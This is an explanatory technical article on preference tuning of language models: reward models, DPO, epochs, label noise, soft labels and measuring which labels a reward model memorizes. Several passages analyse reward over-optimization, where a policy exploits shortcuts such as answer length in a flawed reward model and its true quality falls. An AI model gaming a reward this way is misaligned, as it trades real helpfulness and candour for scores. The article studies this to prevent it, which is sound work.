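# Memorizing and Generalizing Preferences When Feedback Data Is Repeated

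## Preference data, epochs and what a model can learn from them

Preference tuning is the stage of a language model's training in which it learns from comparisons between answers. It follows pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text from a very large corpus, a different skill from answering a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. The model was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers correct this with further training, usually on example answers first and then on judgments about which of two answers is better.

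Human preference judgments are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for them at about $500,000. A developer can train on the data once or several times. The extra passes might make the model memorize individual comparisons, strengthen a surface habit that happened to match the labels, or help the model learn why the labelers chose as they did.

### Collecting a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of its API. Its models wrote 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2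 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs. Other teams show two answers and ask for a rating on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though training generally uses only which answer was preferred.

The "chosen" answer in a pair is only the better of the two, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. In most of the popular datasets, a strong language model, rather than a person, now labels the pairs. Some developers instead set the label by how they generate each answer. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far smaller model of the same family.

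Before training on comparisons, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. SFT shows the model good answers without worse ones to compare them with. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and about 33,000 for the comparisons.

### The reward model

A reward model gives an answer a score. Developers build one by taking a language model, removing the last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and putting in its place a small layer that outputs one number. They then train it so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen answer, $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one, and $m = r_c - r_r$ for the difference, the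 margin. Then

$$p(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, 1 gives 0.73 and 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to both changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning outside a comparison.

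Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label, averaged over the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 1.31 at a margin of −1, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. It never reaches zero, so another pass over the same pairs can still reduce it.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

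The reward model then replaces the labelers. The language model being tuned, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. In this setup the policy never trains on the preference pairs, so anything the reward model memorized or learned incorrectly reaches the policy only through the scores.

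A policy that chases the score without restraint drifts toward answers unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of its starting model. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts $x$ and over answers $y$ that the policy writes, is

$$r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

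where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model (the reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT), and $\beta$ sets the price. The term $d$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that the policy has made a thousand times likelier than the reference model did costs 0.69 points of reward. The penalty also helps to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

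### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

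$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $d^*$ is the value of $d$ for the best policy. The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

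$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x,y_c) - d(x,y_r)\,]\big)$$

The expression inside the sigmoid is again a margin. It measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Training usually starts from the reference model, so every margin begins at zero and every pair begins with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one yields a margin of only 0.14. But the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so small changes per token can produce a large margin. If both answers are 200 tokens long, making each token of the chosen one about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely yields a margin of 2.

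Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to $\sigma(-m)$. This weight is large for pairs that the policy orders wrongly and small for pairs that it already orders correctly and confidently. Unlike the reward-model route, DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. This matters when the data is repeated, because anything the policy memorizes about the pairs is stored in the same network that later responds to users.

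### Epochs and update budgets

An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. It is made up of updates. In each update, the training algorithm computes the average gradient of the loss over a batch of pairs and changes the model's parameters once. With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, one epoch has 2,000 updates and three epochs have 6,000.

That total is the update budget. The same 6,000 updates could instead cover 192,000 different pairs once each. When an experiment compares one epoch with three on the same pairs, the three-epoch model sees each pair three times and also trains three times as long. If it does worse on new pairs, either could be the cause. Holding the budget fixed and varying the number of distinct pairs removes the difference in training time, but the model with fewer repeats then also sees more varied data.

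The number of epochs varies a good deal between training stages. Lambert reports that one epoch is the most common choice for reward models, while Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16. The number of epochs can also understate how often a model trains on the same text. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so the model trains on it eight times in one epoch over the shuffled pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained this way, their reward model overfitted within one epoch, improving on its training data but getting worse on held-out data, which is kept out of training and used to test the model. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons for each prompt in the same batch.

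### Three ways to lower the training loss

A falling training loss shows that the margins on the training pairs are, on the whole, growing, but not why. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules that fit a training set by which other examples they work on. Some rules fit only the training examples. Others also work on new examples from the same source but fail when the source changes. The intended rule works in both cases. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have fitted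 the training pictures, since the moons were smaller.

In preference data, the counterpart of shape is the principle, which is the reason the labels were given. The principle still determines the right label when surface features change. A shortcut is a surface feature that correlates with the labels in the data but is not the reason for them. Memorizing individual pairs differs from learning a principle or a shortcut because it involves no rule that could apply to another pair.

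Suppose that labelers compare answers to questions the model cannot reliably answer, and that they prefer answers that admit uncertainty. In the data these answers are also longer, because the model hedges at length and guesses briefly. One training pair asks when a village bridge went up. The chosen answer takes 45 words to explain that the date is uncertain and where the records might be. The rejected answer is "It was built in 1874." Now take three learners, each of which gives this pair a margin of 2:

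- One has stored the pair. It gives 2 points to an answer it remembers as chosen and nothing to any other text.
- One has learned length, and gives 0.05 points for every word.
- One has learned the principle, and gives 2 points to an answer that admits the uncertainty.

The learners have identical loss on the training pair. In a new pair from the same source, the question is who designed the village's war memorial, and the hedged answer is again 40 words longer than the guess. Another pair breaks this pattern. The question is about the cost of the church, the honest answer is "I don't know", and the other answer is a confident, invented history that is 40 words longer. The learners give the following probabilities to the answer the labelers would choose.

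| What the model learned | Training pair | New pair, same source | New pair, honest answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| This particular pair | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length (shortcut) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Admitting uncertainty (principle) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The middle column corresponds to ordinary held-out data, a random part of the dataset that developers set aside. Testing on it identifies the learner that stored the pair, but only the last column distinguishes the other two. Their difference would soon show in use, since reinforcement learning against the length scorer would produce longer answers but not more candid ones.

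Actual models mix these strategies. A learner that gives 1 point for admitting uncertainty and 0.025 points per word matches the other two rule-learners on the first two pairs. On the last pair, the two scores cancel, so its probability is 0.50, the same as pure memory. The middle column is therefore needed to distinguish this learner from pure memory. Accuracy also doesn't show partial reliance on length. A learner that gives 1.2 points for admitting uncertainty and 0.02 per word still picks the honest short answer, at a probability of 0.60, although length supplied 40% of its margin in training.

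*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains where such mixtures come from. It analyzes DPO with a simplified policy in which every feature of an answer has one weight, so the margin splits into a part from the features that matter and a part from features that only correlate with them. At the first update all margins are near zero, and the change in each weight is proportional to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers. In the village example, length differs by 40 words on average, so it gains weight from the first step. The paper then shows that length generally keeps some weight at the optimum, even with unlimited data from the same distribution. The derivation assumes that margins stay small, and repeated training tends to make them larger, but the paper's experiments with neural networks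 and language models show the same pattern.

Researchers already test models on pairs with the surface pattern reversed, like the one about the church. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used DPO to tune a small Llama model on pairs where the safe answer is always preferred and usually has more emojis, then tested it on pairs where the safe answer usually has fewer. To correct for this shortcut, they added 500 ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in emojis. Accuracy on the reversed pairs was 59.3% with randomly picked ties and 68.4% with ties picked because the model scored their two answers most differently, which still left nearly a third of the pairs wrong.

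The village example is simpler than real data in two ways. First, length predicts every label in the example, but it is a much weaker predictor in real data. Preferring the longer answer reproduces about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and in PRISM, two large collections of comparisons, according to figures that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects from earlier work. Guessing would reproduce half. But length is only one of many such features, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hardest pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style. Second, the shortcut in real data may be a feature that nobody would think to check. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines data in which all pairs come from the same two models, as with the two Qwen models above. DPO can separate chosen from rejected answers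 in such data by traces of which model wrote them. The share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly differed by about 27% between such data and data from a varied pool of models, although the prompts and the difference in quality were the same.

The labelers in the example are also unusually fond of candor. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters in existing preference datasets marked down hedged answers but did not particularly favor emphatic ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias against hedging in reward models, whose accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

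### When there is no single principle

So far, all the labels have reflected a single reason. Often there are several, or the labelers disagree. The contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, each contractor would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time, and a model that predicted the majority perfectly would still get about one label in six wrong. The contractors' preferences still had a good deal in common. Reward models trained on some of the contractors predicted the preferences of the others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on.

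When labelers disagree, a low training loss can come from memorization. Suppose that half of the labelers reward admitted uncertainty, the other half reward a firm answer, and each pair goes to a random labeler. No rule based on the answers alone can do better than a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, so a model that gets a lower loss on the training pairs has memorized their labels. If both groups also prefer longer answers, length will predict the labels better than either group's principle. Lambert still considers it an open question whether to treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal.

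Instructions can also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training labels but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so a model that had learned the training principle perfectly would have been tested on a different one. Whether a feature is a shortcut or part of the principle also depends on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. On those prompts, length is part of the principle, so a test pair that reverses which answer is longer also changes which answer should win.

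## Why extra epochs can make a reward model worse on new data

The InstructGPT report is the usual reference for training a reward model for only one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues made a single pass over their comparisons because further passes quickly overfitted the model and clearly raised its loss on held-out data. Training was much less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Changing it by up to 50% gave similar results.

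Their fix of keeping all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch addresses the same problem within a single epoch. The comparisons overlap heavily because, in a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28. If the comparisons were shuffled, the same prompt could appear in as many as 36 updates, and what the model had stored in the early updates made the later comparisons easier to fit. The fix considerably improved held-out accuracy and loss. Training also took less compute because the network processed each answer only once.

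The InstructGPT report mentions only that held-out loss rose with extra epochs. This doesn't show whether the model also became worse at ranking answers, because the loss can rise while the ranking stays the same.

### Margins grow after the ranking is right

The loss on a pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, can also be written as $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The slope is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The slope's size falls quickly, from 0.27 at a margin of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If gradient descent acts on a single margin directly, the margin eventually grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates. It never stops growing, but each further point takes about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Likewise, once a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every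 pair, so no finite set of scores minimizes the training loss.

Conflicting labels would stop the reward margin from growing indefinitely. If ten labelers judge the same two answers and split seven to three, the best margin is log(7/3), or about 0.85, and further training keeps it there. But a typical preference dataset has one label per pair, and extra epochs add no new labels. Three passes over such a dataset give the same average loss as one pass over a dataset in which three labelers judged every pair and always agreed.

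Larger margins are costly on held-out data. A pair that the model orders wrongly has a margin of $-m$, and its loss is $m + \log(1+e^{-m})$, which grows almost in proportion to $m$. The loss on a correctly ordered pair can only fall to zero. If the model orders a share $a$ of the held-out pairs correctly and all margins have the same size, the average held-out loss is

$$H(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-a)\,m$$

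Suppose a reward model correctly orders all its training pairs and 70 of 100 held-out pairs, and further training only makes the margins larger.

| Size of every margin | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 70% |

Held-out loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where the predicted probability, σ(0.85) = 0.70, matches the accuracy. Beyond a margin of about 1.8, the loss exceeds 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.50. By that measure the reward model is worse than guessing, although it still picks the preferred answer 70% of the time.

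*A Long Way to Go* (2023) is consistent with this account. It trained its reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually within one or two epochs. For a separate analysis of response length, it trained some of them for five epochs, and held-out accuracy still did not fall significantly.

Whether larger margins do harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order matters. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$. Tripling every score therefore has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third, and the policy moves further from its starting model. A developer can correct this by dividing the scores by three. Rescaling doesn't help if training has enlarged the margins of some pairs far more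 than others, especially if some of those pairs are mislabeled.

### A pair compared only once

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how growing margins can also spoil the ranking. They reduce the problem to a three-armed bandit, which has three options, called arms, each with a fixed reward. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, while arms 2 and 3 have 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and with arm 3 once.

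The thousand comparisons between arms 1 and 2 keep the margin between them close to its true value of 1, since about 730 labels push it up and about 270 push it down. Arm 3 appears in only one comparison, so no other label offsets that result. Arm 1 wins this comparison with probability 0.73, and training then pushes its margin over arm 3 toward infinity. Arm 3 wins with probability 0.27, and the margin then goes toward minus infinity. In that case arm 3 has the highest score, and a policy that maximizes the score chooses an arm worth 0 instead of 1. The fit is poor even when arm 1 wins, because the predicted probability that arm 1 beats arm 3 approaches 1, although arm 3 would win 27% of new comparisons.

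More generally, the paper proves that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-armed problem in which full training makes the loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. That figure is the chance that the rare pair appears exactly once (at least 0.36) multiplied by the chance that its label is wrong (at least 0.26). The construction makes the rare pair rarer as the dataset grows. If the mix of pairs stays fixed instead, every pair eventually has enough labels for the fitted rewards to converge to the true ones.

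Zhu and colleagues use the same setting to explain why stopping early works. If all arms start with equal scores, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about +460 for arm 1, about −460 for arm 2, and either +1 or −1 for arm 3. Arm 1 ranks first whatever the single label was. But arm 3 also scores far above arm 2, although the two are equally good. Early stopping limits the effect of the rare pair but underfits the common one.

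The bandit is only a loose analogy for a language model. One epoch of real training has hundreds or thousands of updates, and a network scores all answers with the same parameters, while the arms of a bandit share none. Shared parameters can help, because other pairs may outweigh a wrong label, but they can also hurt, because the change that stores one label may shift the scores of unrelated answers. In the bandit, a wrong label for arm 3 affects only comparisons that involve arm 3. The held-out prompts of Ouyang and colleagues came from customers who were absent from the training data, so the bandit alone cannot explain why the loss on those prompts rose.

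### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

Zhu and colleagues propose to keep training but to change the labels along the way. A hard label is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. After each epoch, their method replaces the label $y$ of every pair with a mixture of the old label and the model's own prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,y_{\text{old}} + w\,\sigma(m)$$

The loss becomes $-y\log\sigma(m) - (1-y)\log\sigma(-m)$. It is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, which is finite for any label strictly between 0 and 1. In the paper's language-model experiments, $w$ is 0.7. A pair with a margin of 2 after the first epoch then gets a label of 0.92, and its loss is lowest at a margin of 2.4. A pair with a margin of 0.2 gets a label of 0.68, and its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.78.

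The theory compares how fast margins and labels move. A pair's margin moves faster the more often the pair occurs in the data, while $w$ sets how fast the labels move. For a common pair, the margin reaches the value that fits the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the labels drift to 0.5 while the margin is still near zero, so nothing then pushes it away from zero. In the bandit, the lone comparison with arm 3 therefore has almost no effect.

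This works only if training stops in time. The paper also proves that the process has a single resting point, where every label is 0.5 and all answers have the same score. If training reaches that point, the model also loses what it learned from the common pairs. Zhu and colleagues tried a variant that has the true rewards as a resting point, but it did worse and overfitted in preliminary experiments. Their theorem also assumes that labels for common pairs have barely changed by the end of training. With $w$ at 0.7, only 9% of the original label remains after two epochs, so the theorem does not cover the language-model experiments.

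The method still did well in those experiments. Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment to relabel HH, a collection of comparisons from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The held-out loss began to rise after one to two epochs with hard labels, but with soft labels it kept falling until it leveled off. For each method, they tuned a small policy against the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, with the lowest validation loss. The policy's true reward, as scored by the stand-in, fell within a few thousand steps with the hard-label reward model but kept growing with the soft-label one.

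On HH, the accuracy of the hard-label models also dropped significantly, so the extra epochs harmed the ranking as well as the loss. On a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries, accuracy did not drop significantly, but the policies trained against the two kinds of reward model still differed considerably in true reward. Steady held-out accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will be equally useful in reinforcement learning. Some of the method's advantage may come from checkpoint selection rather than labels, since the developers returned to the best checkpoint so far at the end of each epoch. They did this because unsuitable labels in one epoch could damage the model.

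Soft labels can also reinforce a shortcut the model has learned. In the village example, the learner that scores length gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.12 when the other answer is a long invention. If the training data includes that pair and labelers chose "I don't know", one relabeling with $w$ at 0.7 changes its label from 1 to 0.38, which favors the invention. Pairs like this one are the evidence against the shortcut, but the method weakens or reverses their labels because the model gets them wrong, and it can't distinguish them from mislabeled pairs.

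### How many labels are wrong

A reward model that fits every label also fits the wrong ones, so the harm from extra epochs depends partly on how many labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH comparisons in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. The models therefore had not memorized every label, since that would have made every average positive.

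Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge held-out pairs to check whether low margins point to bad labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, compared with 54% of pairs with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. They also divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made that data useful for training. GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, but the agreement between these tests suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

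A reward model can overfit even without wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of preference pairs with the highest margins, where labels are most reliable, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. They attribute this to the model learning surface patterns in these easy pairs. Soft labels kept the training loss above zero and improved performance significantly.

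A simpler technique, label smoothing, gives every pair the same soft label. With a label of 0.9, the best margin is 2.2 for clean and mislabeled pairs alike. Wang and colleagues reported that smoothing reduced the effect of noisy labels. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit. Held-out accuracy was 71.5% with smoothing and 72.1% with hard labels when training on 400,000 pairs, and 68.5% and 68.8% when training on 40,000. In reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, the scores from the smoothed reward models rose while the true quality of the answers fell rapidly. Capping the margins does not correct a wrong label, because the best margin for a mislabeled pair still favors the worse answer.

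Yang and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs, which made over-optimization more severe with most of their reward models. Their own method was less affected. It trains the network to keep producing the chosen answers as text while it learns to score them, which limits how far preference training can change the network's internal features.

### One, two and three epochs compared

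*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the one-epoch rule most directly. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the overall score is the average over the domains. In most domains, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would get 25%. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by the same positive number does not change its result, so a fall on this benchmark cannot come from all margins growing in proportion.

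Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs. Most started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and one group started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The training data was either the Tulu mix, about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, or the Skywork mix, about 80,000 pairs from existing datasets.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
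|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs gave the best average in four of the five configurations. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, since two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with identical settings differed by 0.9 points (60.0 and 59.1). Other changes are clearly larger. A second epoch on the Tulu pairs raised the score by about 3 points at the two lower learning rates, and the score fell by 5.8 points between one and three epochs at the highest rate.

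The learning rate accounts for much of the pattern. Multiplying it by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how far training can move the parameters. With this product in units of 10⁻⁶, the nine runs that started from Tulu and used the Tulu pairs score 57.2 at 1, about 60 at 2 and 3, and a peak of 63.5 at 6. Scores then fall to 61.9 at 9 and to 55.6, 52.9 and 49.8 at 20, 40 and 60. Starting from one epoch at the lowest rate, tripling either the learning rate or the number of epochs raised the score to 60.0. One epoch at that rate had left the model undertrained. After one epoch, before any pair had been repeated, the model trained at the highest rate already scored 4.4 points below the one trained at the middle rate, so repetition cannot be the only cause of its low scores.

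This helps reconcile the sweep with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which lies between the rate at which a second epoch helped Malik and colleagues and the rate at which it hurt. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% hardly mattered, but the highest rate in the sweep is 20 times the lowest. The models, data and batches differ too much to determine the rate at which a second epoch would start to hurt InstructGPT's reward model, but a one-epoch limit clearly means little unless the learning rate is also specified.

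The sweep does not hold the number of updates fixed, so it cannot show whether a second pass is better than the same number of updates on new pairs. Other results in the paper suggest that new pairs help more. The best reward model built on Tulu scored 63.5 with the Tulu pairs alone, 66.7 with the Skywork pairs alone and 68.2 with both. But the Skywork pairs are a different kind of data, so the gain from combining the two sets also reflects variety.

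Malik and colleagues then tested some of these reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from a set of standard tests and the reward model picked one. At the highest learning rate, the average score was 51.5 with the reward model trained for one epoch and 48.0 with the one trained for three. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, so the model trained for three epochs was worse at ranking answers.

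With reinforcement learning, by contrast, the extra epochs made little difference to the reported scores. Malik and colleagues tuned the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its average score on nine tests rose from 54.1 to 60.7 with the one-epoch reward model and to 60.2 with the three-epoch one. That 0.5-point difference is smaller than the 0.8 points between policies trained against the two reward models with identical settings. Nearly all reward models of reasonable quality led to about the same result, as long as they came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. However, the reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not show a decline from over-optimization later in training.

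Malik and colleagues conclude that training for more than one epoch can help in some cases and does not inherently hurt later use. They list the best model for each combination of starting model and data, and eight of those 18 models had trained for two epochs. Training for three epochs brought no strong benefit in any configuration, and they dropped it from the rest of their experiments.

### The rule in current recipes

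How much of the network a developer trains also matters. For their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. They held out 1% of the training pairs and tracked the loss on them. This loss leveled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third, so they trained for two. Growing margins damage held-out loss before other measures, so the second epoch evidently did not inflate the margins much. When they trained all the parameters of a larger model, they used one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting, but they did not report a comparison with two.

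*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a case where one epoch was too few. An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined so that a policy cannot as easily exploit the errors of any one model. With a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted, an ensemble trained for one epoch failed to prevent over-optimization. Preventing it took at least three epochs, and earlier work had used five or more. One possible reason is that an ensemble only protects against errors its members do not share, and one epoch may leave the members too similar.

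Recipes from 2026 vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends "1 epoch only!" for a dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. It calls a validation accuracy of 68% to 75% good and warns that a higher figure often means the model has overfitted to quirks of the labeling. Memorizing training pairs could not raise accuracy on new ones, so this warning applies to shortcuts that work in both the training and validation data. Limiting the number of epochs may not prevent the model from learning these shortcuts, because it starts to rely on a strong one from the first update.

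With little data, developers often make more passes and use a validation set to decide when to stop. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a reward model for plans to undo harm that an AI agent has caused on a computer. The project had 1,130 human comparisons and kept a tenth of them for validation. It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for up to three epochs, with early stopping, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At eight pairs per update, three epochs is about 380 updates, far fewer than one epoch on a large dataset. *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns rewards from comparisons of an agent's behavior rather than text, trains its reward models for 10,000 epochs and also keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. One of its baselines has 2,000 pairs and a batch size of 256, so each epoch has about eight updates.

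Selecting a checkpoint by validation loss guards against inflated margins, but it can discard a later checkpoint that ranks answers better. Selecting by accuracy avoids that problem but is less precise when the validation set is small. With the harm-recovery project's 113 validation pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between one and two epochs in the RewardBench 2 sweep.

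Some developers no longer train their own reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for tuning an open language model, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and uses HH only for its prompts. Its developers don't have to choose how many epochs to train on preference pairs, but any labels or shortcuts that the Skywork model memorized still affect the rewards.

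## Which preference labels reward models memorize

Researchers identify the individual labels a reward model has memorized by training many models, leaving each pair out of some of them, and comparing the results. Held-out loss and accuracy can't identify these labels because they describe a whole dataset. Scores on the training pairs can't either, because a model might have ranked a pair correctly even without training on it.

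### With the pair and without it

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models do on an example when it was in their training data. For a preference pair, let $p$ be the probability that a reward model gives to the actual label. Then

$$\text{memorization} = \text{average } p \text{ with the pair in training} - \text{average } p \text{ without it}$$

Suppose that models trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.95, while models that never saw the pair give it 0.60. Memorization is the difference, 0.35. If the averages for another pair are 0.95 and 0.94, its memorization is only 0.01, because models would have ranked it correctly without training on it. A high training score alone therefore doesn't show that models memorized a label. Memorization can also be 0.35 when the training score is low, as with averages of 0.55 and 0.20.

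The measure has a ceiling because no probability can exceed 1. The learner from the village example that scores only length gives the labelers' choice a probability of 0.88 when that answer is longer and 0.12 when it is shorter. If training on each pair adds 3 points to its margin, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.73. Memorization is then 0.11 for the pair that fits the length rule and 0.61 for the pair that breaks it, although training added the same amount to both margins.

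Duplicates also lower a text's counterfactual memorization, since leaving out one copy does little if the others stay in. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of −0.39 between this measure and the number of near-copies, among news articles that had at least one. Verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a text, usually rises with the number of copies. This matters for preference data because a single ranking produces several pairs that share answers.

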